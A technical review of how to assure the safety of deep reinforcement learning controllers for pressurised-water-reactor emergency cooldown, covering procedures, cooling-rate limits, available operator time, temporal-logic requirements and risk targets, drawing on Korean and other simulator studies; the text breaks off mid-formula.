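# Safety assurance of deep reinforcement learning controllers for nuclear reactor emergency operating procedures

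## Emergency operation, learned controllers and safety assurance

Deep reinforcement learning controllers for nuclear emergency operation are programs that learn, by trial and error in a simulator, to do part of the work that operators do by hand after a reactor accident. Each controller uses a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, to turn plant readings into control actions such as valve positions. Safety assurance means building justified confidence that such a program is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers have tested these controllers in simulators, not in power reactors.

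The controllers would take over work that operators now do by following emergency operating procedures, the written instructions for bringing the plant to a safe state after a reactor trip (the rapid shutdown of the chain reaction). Much of that work is removing heat and lowering pressure at a controlled pace. A neural network can learn to do this in a simulator, but it is much harder to say what evidence would justify relying on it in a real accident, when the plant has little room for error and the crew has little time to step in.

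### The plant after a trip

A pressurised water reactor has two separate water circuits. Pumps drive the primary water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid at around 300 °C. The hot water then flows through tubes inside the steam generators and boils the secondary water around them, producing steam that drives the turbine. *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Daeil Lee, 2023) takes as its reference a three-loop Westinghouse plant whose coolant is normally at 309 °C and 156 kg/cm², or about 15 megapascals (MPa).

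After a trip ends the chain reaction, the fission products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. According to the *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, this decay heat is enough to damage the fuel if nothing removes it. The steam generators usually remove it. Auxiliary feedwater pumps send water into them from a storage tank, the water boils, and the steam flows through dump valves to the condenser. If the condenser is out of service, relief valves release the steam to the atmosphere instead. Opening the valves wider cools the primary circuit faster, so their position largely determines how fast it cools.

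Eventually the decay heat no longer makes enough steam for this to work. A second system, residual heat removal, then pumps the coolant through its own heat exchanger. In NRC training material, this phase cools the coolant from 350 °F (177 °C) to below 200 °F (93 °C). Lee set his emergency controller's goal at the point where this phase can begin, 170 °C and 29.5 kg/cm² (2.9 MPa) in his plant.

The pressuriser controls pressure. It is a tank connected to the primary circuit, with steam in its upper part and water below. Electric heaters raise the pressure by boiling some of the water, and a spray of cooler water lowers it by condensing some of the steam. If the pressure rises too far, relief valves open, with safety valves as backup. Water contracts as it cools, so a drop in coolant temperature lowers both the level in the tank and the pressure. An operator who changes temperature, level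 or pressure will usually disturb the other two. The equipment is coupled too, because the spray draws its water from the outlet of a reactor coolant pump, and stopping the pumps removes most of the force that drives it.

In a loss-of-coolant accident, primary water escapes through a break, and the plant's safety injection systems use pumps and tanks to push borated water into the circuit. The NRC ranks these systems by the pressure they can work against. High-pressure injection serves small breaks, where the circuit stays at high pressure. Passive tanks empty into the circuit once the pressure drops far enough, and low-pressure injection supplies large flows after a big break has sharply reduced the pressure.

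That division of labour leaves a gap when a small leak opens and high-pressure injection fails. Coolant drains away, but the pressure stays too high for the low-pressure pumps to inject water. Operators can respond with an aggressive cooldown, quickly releasing steam from the steam generators to cool and depressurise the primary circuit until low-pressure injection can start. The cooldown must be fast enough to avoid uncovering the core but stay within the plant's limit on cooling rate.

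### What happens automatically and what operators do

Plants already automate the fastest responses. The reactor protection system compares plant readings with preset thresholds. *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant* (Bae, Kim and Lee, 2023) describes how this system generates the trip signal and the signals that start the safety systems. On such a signal, the high-pressure injection pumps automatically switch their supply to the emergency water tank and begin pumping.

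Operators then take over. They confirm that the automatic actions occurred, work out what state the plant is in, and steer it towards a stable shutdown, which can take hours. Lee observes that full-power operation is highly automated, while start-up, shutdown and emergency operation still depend largely on manual control. He aimed his controllers only at the manual part.

Two of the five outputs of Lee's emergency policy switch the safety injection pump and its valve on or off. Such a controller could therefore stop equipment that the protection system had started. Operators can do the same under their procedures when conditions allow, so the design is not unusual, but it means that an intact protection system cannot by itself make up for a bad policy.

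### Event-based and symptom-based procedures

Early emergency procedures mostly assumed that the crew knew what had gone wrong. According to an older report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), procedures generally covered postulated single events, but experience at some plants had shown a need for procedures that work whatever the initiating event. In the United States, the reactor vendor Combustion Engineering revised its emergency guidelines in response to requirements that the regulator issued after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

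Two kinds of emergency operating procedure now coexist. With an event-based procedure, operators first identify the accident, such as a steam generator tube rupture, and then follow the actions written for it. With a symptom-based procedure, they monitor readings of the plant's state and restore whatever is deteriorating, without needing to diagnose the accident. In *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), the IAEA accepts both kinds for the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, but prefers symptom-based ones.

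Event-based procedures let the crew choose the best response only after they have identified the event correctly. Safety analysts study a finite list of accidents and few combinations of them. Most event-based procedures also assume that the accident will unfold in a set way and lack links to one another, so the crew has no prepared method if, for example, a steam line breaks during a loss of coolant.

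ABB Combustion Engineering's *System 80+ Emergency Operations Guidelines*, written for a later reactor design by the same vendor, list other reasons diagnosis can fail: operator mistakes and broken instruments that distort the pattern of symptoms, multiple failures, and accidents that nobody had analysed. In case the diagnosis is wrong, operators keep checking a set of safety functions while they follow an event-specific guideline, and they consider moving to the symptom-based guideline if the checks fail.

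The Korean scheme that Lee describes follows the same logic. After a trip, the crew carries out standard actions and tries to diagnose the event. If they succeed, they use the matching event-based optimal recovery procedure. If they fail, or if the chosen procedure does not keep the safety functions within their criteria, they switch to the symptom-based functional recovery procedure. In this procedure, they identify which safety functions need attention and carry out a "success path" for each, a known way to restore it with the equipment still available.

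A safety function is a condition or action that prevents core damage or limits the release of radiation. Lee lists nine. ABB Combustion Engineering uses essentially the same nine and ranks them, partly by how quickly each can be lost and partly by whether others depend on it.

| Rank (ABB Combustion Engineering) | Safety function | Purpose (Lee) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactivity control | Shut the reactor down and reduce heat production |
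| 2 | Maintenance of vital auxiliaries | Keep the supporting systems, such as electric power, working |
| 3 | Reactor coolant inventory control | Maintain the volume or mass of coolant |
| 4 | Reactor coolant pressure control | Maintain the pressure of the coolant system |
| 5 | Core heat removal | Move heat from the core into the coolant |
| 6 | Reactor coolant heat removal | Move heat out of the coolant system |
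| 7 | Containment isolation | Close the valves in lines that pass through the containment |
| 8 | Containment pressure and temperature control | Keep the containment from damage |
| 9 | Hydrogen control | Control the hydrogen concentration |

Rapid cooldown after a small leak involves at least the third to sixth of these at once. ABB Combustion Engineering notes that inventory and pressure depend on each other in a pressurised water reactor, so an action taken to control one also affects the other.

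### Steps that are rules and steps that are goals

Some steps in a procedure translate directly into software. Lee gives the example of a reactor coolant pump that the operator must switch off once pressure falls below 97 kg/cm² (9.5 MPa). A programmer can write this step as a single if-then rule because it has a numerical condition and an on-off action. Lee calls this discrete control and also uses such rules for the pressuriser heaters and the feedwater pumps.

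Other steps give only a result to achieve. For example, the operator must cool the plant by adjusting the steam dump valve while keeping temperature and pressure within a permitted band, but the procedure does not specify how far to open the valve. The right position depends on the decay heat, the size of the leak, the feedwater flow and the operator's earlier actions. Lee calls this continuous control. He classifies actions more by purpose than by hardware. The injection pump is either on or off, but he includes it in this group because the operator uses it to hold the water level in the pressuriser within a range.

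Researchers have proposed learned controllers for this second group. Bae and colleagues argue that conventional tools suit it poorly. A rule-based program can handle only situations for which someone has written a rule. A proportional-integral controller, the standard industrial device, corrects a reading according to its present and accumulated error. It normally links one reading to one actuator, but a single valve on the coolant circuit can affect pressure, level and heat removal together. Bae and colleagues also cite human error, which caused 20 unplanned reactor trips in South Korea over a decade. But control room operators caused only four of those during start-up and shutdown, and the figure does not directly measure how well crews handle accidents.

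The argument from complexity is also weaker than it appears. In one start-up task, Lee compared a learned controller with conventional ones whose settings he had tuned by reinforcement learning. The conventional controllers had a smaller average pressure error (0.18 kg/cm² against 0.28) and held the water level more closely. The learned controller's advantage was moving the valves less often, which reduces wear. Bae and colleagues object that a similar comparison by Lee and co-workers ignored possible conflicts between controllers with different objectives. Such conflicts may well matter more in an accident than in a slow start-up, but anyone proposing a learned controller for emergencies should still have to show that a well-tuned conventional one would not be good enough.

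### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning finds a control rule by trying actions and scoring the results. At each time step, the controller receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and responds with an action. The simulator then computes the next state and returns it with a number, called the reward. The control rule, which maps states to actions, is called the policy. An episode is one complete run from a starting condition to success, failure or a time limit. Training runs many episodes and makes small changes to the policy as it proceeds.

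In Lee's emergency controller, the state has 17 entries, made up of five physical readings (including coolant temperature and pressuriser level) and the condition of 12 pieces of equipment. The controller sets three valves and switches the injection pump and its valve. Every second, the reward is calculated from the plant's distance from a target pressure and a target temperature, the latter based on the time since the trip. The reward is at most zero and becomes more negative as the plant moves further from these targets. An episode ends in failure if the plant leaves its permitted band of pressure and temperature, and in success when residual heat removal can begin. Bae and colleagues, working on start-up, instead gave a reward only when the controller met its objective, so they did not have to balance several distances against each other.

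The aim of training is to maximise the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counted a little less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training uses the sum because a good action may look bad at first. For example, releasing steam early uses up water from the steam generators, and the benefit arrives later, when low-pressure injection starts. Training therefore needs an estimate of the total that will follow from taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a). A table could hold these values if there were only a few states, but temperatures and pressures vary continuously. *Possibilities of reinforcement learning for nuclear power plants* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that this makes a complete table practically impossible. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network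 instead of the table. The network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training alters them until the outputs are useful.

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that both Lee and Bae and colleagues chose, trains two kinds of network together. The critic estimates Q. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates highly. "Soft" refers to an extra term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied:

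Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

In this formula, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, E is the average over them, π(a′|s′) is the probability that the policy picks a′ in s′, and α sets the weight given to variety in the actions. The policy therefore tries many actions where the best one is still unclear and mostly repeats one action where it is plainly better. The algorithm also stores past experience and reuses it, which helps when a simulator is slow.

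The 17 inputs to Lee's policy do not include the type of accident or the size of the break, so, like a symptom-based procedure, it responds to readings without a diagnosis. However, it was trained on particular accidents that someone chose to simulate, so it may have the main weakness of event-based procedures in a form that a reader cannot see.

### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation is checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. For a learned cooldown controller, verification might involve showing that the cooling rate stays below the limit in every condition the specification covers. Validation would involve checking whether those conditions resemble real accidents, and whether a crew could work with the controller in a real control room.

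Nuclear engineers also verify and validate written procedures, though they use the terms in a slightly different sense. ABB Combustion Engineering uses verification to show that a procedure's technical content is accurate and complete, and validation to show that operators can use it, for instance by having them work through it on a simulator. The company states that nobody had yet validated its System 80+ guidelines on a simulator of that specific plant. The IAEA also asks for a thermohydraulic analysis (a calculation of how heat and coolant move through the plant) to show that the operator actions for each safety function can withstand the most severe challenge to that function. This is a fair standard for a learned controller that would carry out the same actions, but it is harder to apply because reviewers can't judge a network's weights step by step as they can a written procedure.

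Assurance includes the evidence from verification and validation, and the argument that connects this evidence to a claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A high score in a simulator is one piece of evidence, but someone still has to explain why it should carry over to the plant.

Such evidence applies only to the version of the controller that produced it. Lee stopped training when the average reward levelled off, after more than 800 episodes, and only then ran his test. The controllers at issue also have weights that are fixed once training ends. A policy that kept learning in the plant would come to differ from the version its engineers had tested. Even with fixed weights, a policy trained with soft actor-critic can respond differently to the same readings, because it chooses actions by probability. To get the same action every time, engineers must also switch off this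 random choice, for example by always taking the centre of the distribution.

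## Safety margins, available time and the requirements they impose

Anyone who claims that a cooldown controller is safe enough must specify how close it may bring the plant to each limit and how quickly it must act. Engineers can calculate both for a given leak, and both vary greatly with its size.

### Margin and available time

A safety margin is the distance between the value a variable reaches and the limit it must not cross. For a variable x(t) with an upper limit L, the margin over a whole accident is

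m = L − max x(t)

The formula uses the maximum because a single excursion can cause damage even if the average is good. For the core, the usual variable is peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature anywhere on the metal tubes that hold the fuel. In the cooldown studies described here, the core is considered damaged when this temperature exceeds 1,204 °C. If the cladding peaks at 900 °C, the margin is 304 °C. A negative margin means the plant crossed the limit.

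Available time is the time from the start of an event to the last moment at which an action can still succeed. Let PCT(b, s) be the peak cladding temperature when the break has diameter b and the cooldown starts s minutes into the event. The available time for that break is the largest s for which PCT(b, s) is at or below 1,204 °C, which is the start time at which the margin falls to zero.

Operators also need time to reach the right step. In an analysis that the NRC published for a two-loop Westinghouse plant, the window for action was longer than the time operators needed, and the difference counted as additional time. Some researchers define available time differently. *Management of the SBLOCA sequences with HPIS failure in VVER-1000/V320 reactors*, by Redondo-Valero, Queral and colleagues, first subtracts about ten minutes for the crew to reach the step and calls the remainder the available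 time. A figure of 15 minutes in that paper would be about 25 minutes under the definition used here.

The available time also depends on when counting starts, since some studies count from the leak and others from the reactor trip. Ham, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *RCD success criteria estimation based on allowable coping time*, simulated breaks of several sizes in the APR1400, a large Korean reactor. The reactor tripped a minute and a half after the leak with a 2-inch break, but more than 27 minutes after it with a half-inch break.

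### Why the cooldown has to be fast

Redondo-Valero and colleagues simulated a 1.5-inch break in a VVER-1000, a Russian-designed pressurised water reactor, with high-pressure injection failed and no action by the crew. The pressure dropped quickly, then levelled off just above the 6 MPa at which the passive tanks begin to inject. The core started to uncover about 95 minutes after the leak opened. The tanks injected at about 113 minutes, but by then the water level was too low, and core damage followed at about 130 minutes, after some 210 tonnes of coolant had escaped.

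The primary pressure stays high because the leak is too small to carry away all the decay heat. The rest has to pass through the steam generators, so the primary water stays at least as hot as the water boiling on the secondary side, where valves hold the steam at high pressure. Opening the dump valves lowers the steam pressure and the boiling temperature, so the primary circuit cools and its pressure falls. In the three-loop Westinghouse plant that Redondo-Valero and colleagues also modelled, the passive tanks inject below 4.4 MPa and the low-pressure pumps below 1.5 MPa. Water boils at about 198 °C at 1.5 MPa, so if the primary coolant is boiling, it has to cool to roughly that temperature before the low-pressure pumps can inject.

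Larger breaks avoid this problem because enough coolant escapes to bring the pressure down. In the VVER model, breaks of 2.5 inches or more needed no cooldown. Very small leaks drain the circuit so slowly that the crew has hours. Between these extremes, the available time falls steeply as the break size increases, as shown by the times Ham and colleagues calculated with auxiliary feedwater running but no cooldown and no water from the passive tanks.

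| Break diameter (inches) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes from trip to core damage | 1,054 | 509 | 296 | 181 | 119 | 85 | 65 |

These are upper bounds on the available time, because a cooldown that starts a minute before core damage achieves nothing.

### Why it must not be too fast

When the coolant cools quickly, the inner surface of the reactor vessel cools and contracts while the outer wall is still hot. This puts the inner surface in tension, and the pressure inside the vessel adds to that tension. Cold steel also cracks more easily than hot steel, especially after years of neutron irradiation. Engineers call this combination pressurised thermal shock, and plants guard against it by limiting the cooling rate to 100 °F (55.6 °C) per hour, which the studies round to 55 or 56 °C.

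Such limits are based on the effect on future fatigue life, according to *Heatup And Cooldown Rate Limits*, from a US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook. Slightly exceeding a limit therefore normally shortens the vessel's life but does not break it immediately. A large excess could break an old, embrittled vessel. Components such as the pressuriser may have their own limits, though *Exceeding Heatup And Cooldown Rates*, in the same handbook, describes most of these as less strict.

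Operators also have to keep pressure and temperature inside a permitted band. If the temperature falls while the pressure stays up, the plant reaches the upper edge of the band, above which the pressure is too high for a vessel at that temperature. If the pressure falls well ahead of the temperature, the plant reaches the lower edge, below which the water is too close to boiling. The path in Lee's emergency test runs from 260 °C and 80 kg/cm² (7.8 MPa) down to 170 °C and 2.9 MPa.

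That starting point is more than 30 °C below boiling, and Lee's controller had a safety injection pump. In the small breaks that Ham and colleagues simulated without injection, the coolant leaving the core was close to boiling before the reactor tripped, and it then stayed at the boiling point. Before any controller acts, that accident has already violated a lower edge meant to prevent boiling. Lee's test is therefore evidence that the controller can stay inside the band in a milder event than a cooldown with failed injection.

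### The time budget

At a constant cooling rate r, the time needed to cool from T₀ to T₁ is

t = (T₀ − T₁) / r

Cooling from 260 °C to 170 °C takes about 98 minutes at the limit of 55 °C per hour and 108 minutes at 50 °C per hour. A controller that stays 5 °C per hour below the limit, to allow for noisy sensors and slow valves, therefore takes about ten minutes longer.

Those ten minutes are also the most delay the controller could make up. If it planned to cool at 50 °C per hour and started eight minutes late, it could speed up to the limit of 55 °C per hour and still finish on time. If it planned to cool at 55 °C per hour, it would finish as late as it started, because it could not cool any faster without breaking the limit.

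The real budget is probably tighter than the formula suggests, because the dump valves pass less steam as the steam pressure falls, so the cooldown rate may drop towards the end even with the valves wide open. The time needed also depends on the target. Seoung, Bae and Lee (2025) trained a controller for this manoeuvre in *Evaluation of Noise Robustness of DRL-Based Autonomous Aggressive Cooldown Control*. Their end point of 177 °C and 285.1 psia (1.97 MPa) takes seven or eight minutes less to reach from the same start.

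When the core is losing coolant, a slower cooldown has to start earlier. In the VVER model with the 1.5-inch break, a cooldown at 60 °C per hour saved the core even when it began about 103 minutes into the accident, but at 30 °C per hour, starting at 90 minutes was too late. Across all the break sizes that needed action, the shortest time left after the ten-minute allowance for the crew was 2,900 seconds at the faster rate and zero at the slower one.

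### How much time the crew has

Fynan, Cho and Ahn (2018), in *Cooldown procedure success criteria map*, calculated the function PCT(b, s) for the OPR1000, an earlier Korean reactor, for breaks from 0.5 to 2.5 inches in diameter and a fixed cooling rate of 55.6 °C per hour. A full grid of simulations would have been slow, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between runs and estimates its own uncertainty, and chose further runs adaptively. About 100 runs of MARS, a Korean code for reactor accidents, were enough. Leak flows and heat-up times each ranged over several orders of magnitude, so they had to rescale break size and start time before the interpolation would work. An analyst can use the resulting map to find the margin for any start time or the available time for any break, and most of this information would be lost in a single figure for available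 time.

Risk analysts have often used a single figure for the time available to operators. Kim and Han (2019), in *Variability of plant risk due to variable operator allowable time*, examined a risk model of two Korean units, Hanul 3 and 4, in which the cooldown counts as successful only if it begins within 15 minutes of the leak. In the model, the crew has a 0.59 probability of missing this deadline. Kim and Han then simulated a 2-inch break with high-pressure injection failed and opened the dump valves at different times after the trip, keeping the cooldown rate to 56 °C per hour. Starting the cooldown at 10, 20 or 30 minutes prevented core damage, but with a start at 40 minutes, the cladding exceeded 1,204 °C.

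For that break, the true deadline is between 30 and 40 minutes, at least twice the model's deadline. The 0.59 figure is a poor measure of how crews would perform because it depends on a deadline that is much too strict for many leaks. An advocate of a learned controller could easily make it look better than it is by comparing it with this number.

Still, the crew has little time to spare. The cooldown step is in the symptom-based procedure, which they use only after the event-based one. Ham and colleagues estimated from simulator data that APR1400 operators need about 35 minutes after the trip to reach this step, assuming no mistakes. With that delay and a cooldown limit of 55 °C per hour, their simulated breaks of 1.75 and 2 inches ended in core damage. Even starting the cooldown 30 minutes after the trip delayed core damage in the 2-inch break by only about 12 minutes compared with no cooldown.

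This contradicts Kim and Han's result for a 30-minute start. I would not expect the two deadlines to agree, because the plants differ and Ham and colleagues were deliberately pessimistic, leaving out the passive tanks and allowing only one dump valve. Still, the disagreement shows how much the deadline depends on which equipment works. Redondo-Valero and colleagues found the same dependence in the VVER model, where the number of working tanks and low-pressure pumps mattered far more than a 20% increase in core power.

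In the Hanul model, the crew's failure to start the cooldown on time accounts for more than 98% of the probability that the cooldown fails. A learned controller that waits for the crew to switch it on would not reduce this contribution, even if it held the cooling rate more steadily than a person could. To save any of the 35 minutes, it would have to recognise the need for a cooldown or help the crew to do so. Kim and Han recommend giving the cooldown a higher priority in the procedures, which could save some of the same time without a neural network.

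### Turning the procedure into requirements

A requirement is testable if two people viewing the same recording of a run would agree on whether the controller met it. "Cool the plant promptly without excessive stress" is not testable. The cooldown needs at least five kinds of requirement, and the table gives examples for a plant like Lee's.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Hard limit | Coolant temperature falls by no more than 55 °C in any 60 minutes, and steam generator level stays between 6% and 50% |
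| Goal with a deadline | The dump valves open within 30 minutes of the trip, and the plant reaches 170 °C and 2.9 MPa within a further 110 minutes |
| Forbidden action | The controller never stops a working injection pump while the coolant is at its boiling point |
| Permitted movement | A dump valve moves by at most 5 percentage points in 10 seconds |
| Lost signal | If the temperature reading is missing for 5 seconds, the controller holds the valves, raises an alarm and hands over to the fallback controller |

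The level range comes from Lee's list of success criteria, and the 30 minutes from Kim and Han's 2-inch break. The 110 minutes allows time for cooling at 50 °C per hour. The figures for valve movement and lost signals are illustrative, and a plant's engineers would have to derive their own from its valves and sensors.

Each line needs some thought about the physics. Holding the valves in position is a sensible first response to a lost temperature reading, because closing them stops the cooldown and opening them fully may exceed the cooling rate limit. This is only a temporary measure, because the cooling rate will drift while nobody is adjusting it.

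Even the rate limit is ambiguous. If it applies only to the total fall over an hour, a controller could lower the temperature by 55 °C in ten minutes and then wait for fifty, which would meet the requirement but subject the vessel wall to a severe shock. A second limit over a shorter period would prevent this. Requirements can also contain simple errors. Lee's list reverses the rate criterion, giving it as a cooling rate above 55 °C per hour, although the rest of his work treats that figure as a rate to keep to. A human reader corrects this without noticing, but an automatic test would apply the criterion as written.

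### Two requirements in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a notation for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. A computer can check such a statement against a recorded run. The two main time operators are G[a,b], which means "at every moment from a to b", and F[a,b], which means "at some moment from a to b". The arrow → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".

Let T be the coolant temperature in °C, P the pressure in MPa, and D the fall in T over the preceding 60 minutes. Let c be 1 at the moment the cooldown starts and 0 at all other times. With time in minutes since the trip, the rate limit and the deadline become

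φ₁ = G[0,180] (D ≤ 55)

φ₂ = G[0,60] (c = 1 → F[0,110] (T ≤ 170 ∧ P ≤ 2.9))

The first formula means that at every moment in the three hours after the trip, the temperature has fallen by no more than 55 °C in the past hour. The second means that if the cooldown starts in the first hour, the temperature and pressure are both at or below their targets at some moment in the following 110 minutes.

A controller that never starts the cooldown meets both requirements, because the temperature doesn't fall too fast and c is never 1, so the condition in φ₂ never applies. The specification therefore also needs F[0,30] (c = 1), which requires the cooldown to start within 30 minutes of the trip.

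The logic also gives each run a score, called its robustness. For φ₁ the score is 55 minus the largest value of D, so a run whose largest fall in any hour is 52 °C scores +3, and one whose largest fall is 58 °C scores −3. This score is the safety margin defined earlier. For "and" the score is the smaller of the two parts' scores, and for F it is the highest score in the interval. Since φ₂ mixes degrees with megapascals, someone has to decide how many degrees count as much as one megapascal, and that decision affects which runs look closest to failure.

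### Requirements that the procedure leaves out

Procedures are written for trained operators, who already know, for example, that boiling a steam generator dry serves no purpose. A learned controller lacks this background knowledge, so its designers need a systematic way to find the unstated assumptions in the procedure.

HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, identifies hazards using guide words. A team takes each quantity in the design, such as feedwater flow, and asks what would happen with "no" flow, "less", "more", "reverse" or "late". STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control actions. For each action, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, perform it, perform it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long.

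Not opening the dump valve after high-pressure injection has failed, for example, leads to core damage, which the procedure already covers. Opening it can be dangerous if a tube has ruptured in the steam generator it serves, because radioactive primary water may escape to the atmosphere with the steam. It can also be dangerous if no feedwater is arriving. The success criteria that Kim and Han quote for the cooldown include auxiliary feedwater to both steam generators, so the controller should check for it before and during the cooldown.

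If the pressure is lowered for too long, the nitrogen that drives water out of the passive tanks can follow the last of the water into the primary circuit, where it may collect in the steam generator tubes and hinder cooling. The Westinghouse accident sequence described by Redondo-Valero and colleagues therefore includes a separate manual step to isolate or vent the tanks. A controller that only moves the dump valves cannot carry out this step, so it must be required to stop lowering the pressure at a set point until it receives a signal that someone has isolated the tanks.

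Applying the HAZOP guideword "no flow" to the reactor coolant pumps raises the question of whether the cooldown rate limit is low enough. Ham and colleagues assume that operators stop these pumps six minutes after the trip, after which density differences in the water keep it circulating. In *Issue 79 unanalyzed reactor vessel thermal stress during natural convection cooldown*, the NRC considered whether cooling in this way could overstress the vessel. It assumed that, if so, the remedy would be to cool more slowly than 100 °F per hour. The safe limit may therefore be lower in the accident that allows the least time.

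Neither method can prove that the list is complete, and both depend on participants who know the plant, but the list gives testers something to work from. A staged method from the University of York for assuring machine learning also starts with safety requirements of this sort.

### From plant risk to a target for the controller

Nuclear risk analysts express a plant's overall risk as its core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per year. Kim and Han show that this frequency depends on the cooldown in a simple way:

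CDF = a·p + b

Here p is the probability that the cooldown fails when the plant needs it, a is how often the plant needs it, and b is the risk from everything else. The value of a is roughly the frequency of small leaks and steam generator tube ruptures, multiplied by the probability that high-pressure injection fails.

To derive a reliability requirement for the cooldown, designers set the core damage frequency they will accept from this sequence and divide it by the frequency of leaks in which high-pressure injection also fails. In a hypothetical example, such leaks occur once in 1,000 years of operation, high-pressure injection fails once in 1,000 demands, and the designers accept one core damage accident from this sequence in 100 million years. The cooldown's failure probability must then be at most 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁶ = 0.01.

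The controller gets only part of that, since valves, feedwater pumps and sensors can fail too. For small probabilities,

p ≈ p(controller) + p(equipment)

If equipment failure accounts for 0.004 of the illustrative target, the controller's own probability of failure on demand must be below 0.006. In the Hanul model, causes other than a late start by the crew contribute up to about 0.012 to p, which alone could exceed the target however good the controller is.

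Kim and Han's results also show how far it is worth reducing p, the probability that the cooldown fails. Core damage frequency at the Hanul units would fall by about 10% if the cooldown never failed and rise by 6.9% if it always failed. Because the relation is linear, cutting p from 0.59 to 0.1 would reduce the frequency by about 8.3%. Cutting p to 0.01 would reduce it by 9.8%, and a further factor of ten would add less than 0.2 percentage points. The benefit is larger for the accidents concerned, with the chance of core damage falling by up to 40% after a small leak and by up to 64% after a tube rupture.

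On these numbers, a target failure probability between 0.1 and 0.01 would capture most of the benefit. Such a target is modest by the standards of reactor protection and easier to demonstrate by testing than a much smaller one. But the calculation multiplies the probability that injection fails by the probability that the cooldown fails, which is right only if the failures are independent. If a lost power supply or faulty pressure sensor can cause both, the true risk is higher.

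The target for failure on demand also covers only failures to act when needed. A controller that meets it could still make the plant less safe by opening the dump valves during normal operation or stopping a working injection pump. Such actions create new accidents and need their own limit, stated as a frequency per year.

### When limits conflict

For some leaks, cooling the reactor within the rate limit cannot prevent core damage. Ham and colleagues calculated the cooldown rate needed if operators could ignore the limit. When cooldown started late after a small break, the required rate reached up to 215 °C per hour, about four times the permitted value. For a 2-inch break with five minutes left, even fully opening one dump valve was not enough.

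Westinghouse procedures deal with the conflict by setting the priority in advance. According to Redondo-Valero and colleagues, operators cool at 55 °C per hour until the core exit temperature passes 650 °C, then open the valves fully and accept whatever cooling rate results. In the simulations of the three-loop plant, this still left at least 460 seconds to act. The priority is easy to defend because a severe cooldown might damage the vessel, while a core already uncovered and overheating will certainly be damaged if nothing changes.

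The same rule can go into the controller's specification. If E is the core exit temperature, the rate limit becomes G[0,180] (E ≤ 650 → D ≤ 55). However, D is measured over the previous hour, so it still includes the earlier rapid fall after emergency cooling has brought E back below 650 °C. A test would then fail the controller even though it had acted correctly. To prevent this, the exception has to stay in force for at least an hour after E has recovered.

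Designers could instead let the controller learn the trade-off by giving it a penalty for fast cooling and a larger one for core damage. Nobody could then say in advance at what point it would sacrifice the vessel, and that point might change each time they retrained it. The plant's owner and the regulator can review a written threshold before any accident.

Waiting for the threshold also reduces the time available. In the VVER model, waiting for 650 °C left as little as 190 seconds, whereas acting at 350 °C, as some procedures for that reactor specify, left at least 1,352 seconds. Exceeding the rate limit moderately from the start, say at 80 °C per hour, might save the core with less stress on the vessel than opening the valves fully at the last moment. To choose that rate well, a controller would need to know the size of the break, which operators cannot measure directly and Lee's policy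 does not take as an input. Until someone shows that a controller can estimate break size reliably, a fixed threshold seems the better rule, even though it will sometimes delay action too long.

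## Learned controllers tried on emergency and degraded operation

Most learned controllers for nuclear plants perform planned operations such as start-up, and Seoung and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely attempted emergencies. Two Korean groups have trained controllers to cool a plant after a leak. Others have worked on faults in a small reactor that is still running, the loss of the coolant pumps in a submarine, and the timing of a late action to save the containment building.

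### A controller for a loss-of-coolant accident

*Autonomous Emergency Operation of Nuclear Power Plant Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Kim, 2021) presents a controller for the cooldown after a loss-of-coolant accident, and Lee also describes it in his thesis. The controller was trained in the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a fast, simplified model of a three-loop Westinghouse plant.

The physical readings among the policy's 17 inputs are coolant temperature, the level and pressure in the pressuriser, and the level and pressure in the steam generators. The inputs pass through two hidden layers of 64 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. Three of the five outputs set the positions of the pressuriser spray, auxiliary feedwater and steam dump valves, anywhere from closed to fully open. A network of this shape has only about 5,600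 weights. Lee's if-then rules also control the valves that normally add and drain coolant.

One of the rules may have left the policy's spray control, one of its five outputs, with almost no effect in the test. The rule stops the reactor coolant pumps below 9.5 MPa, and the test path starts at 7.8 MPa. If the rule works as written, the pumps are off for the whole cooldown, and the spray can do little without them.

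No controller could reach the maximum reward of zero, because the plant starts far above the target pressure. Lee observed that successful runs scored above about −65. The score levelled off after more than 800 episodes, so training had stopped improving the controller, but this does not show how much better another controller might do.

Lee tested the controller on one simulated loss-of-coolant accident. It brought the plant to the point where residual heat removal can begin and stayed within the permitted pressure and temperature band. Lee says it also kept to the cooling rate of 55 °C per hour. He does not give the size of the break or the number of runs, and his simulator produces no signal noise. A later section discusses how little one successful test can prove.

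Lee's reward may also encourage cooling too fast after a delay, because its target temperature keeps falling with the time since the trip. If that target falls at 55 °C per hour, a controller on schedule cools exactly at the limit, and one that is behind must exceed the limit to catch up.

### Rewarding a controller for cooling at the limit

Seoung and colleagues judge their aggressive-cooldown controller mainly by how closely it holds the cooling rate to 55.6 °C per hour. They do not list the controller's inputs or say which simulator or leak size they used.

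The target of 55.6 °C per hour is also the plant's limit. A controller whose errors fall evenly on both sides of the target will therefore exceed the limit half the time, however small the errors are.

Seoung and colleagues trained controllers with four different rewards. With d as the distance between the cooling rate and the target, in °C per hour, the rewards are

r₁ = 1000(1 − d/5) when d < 5

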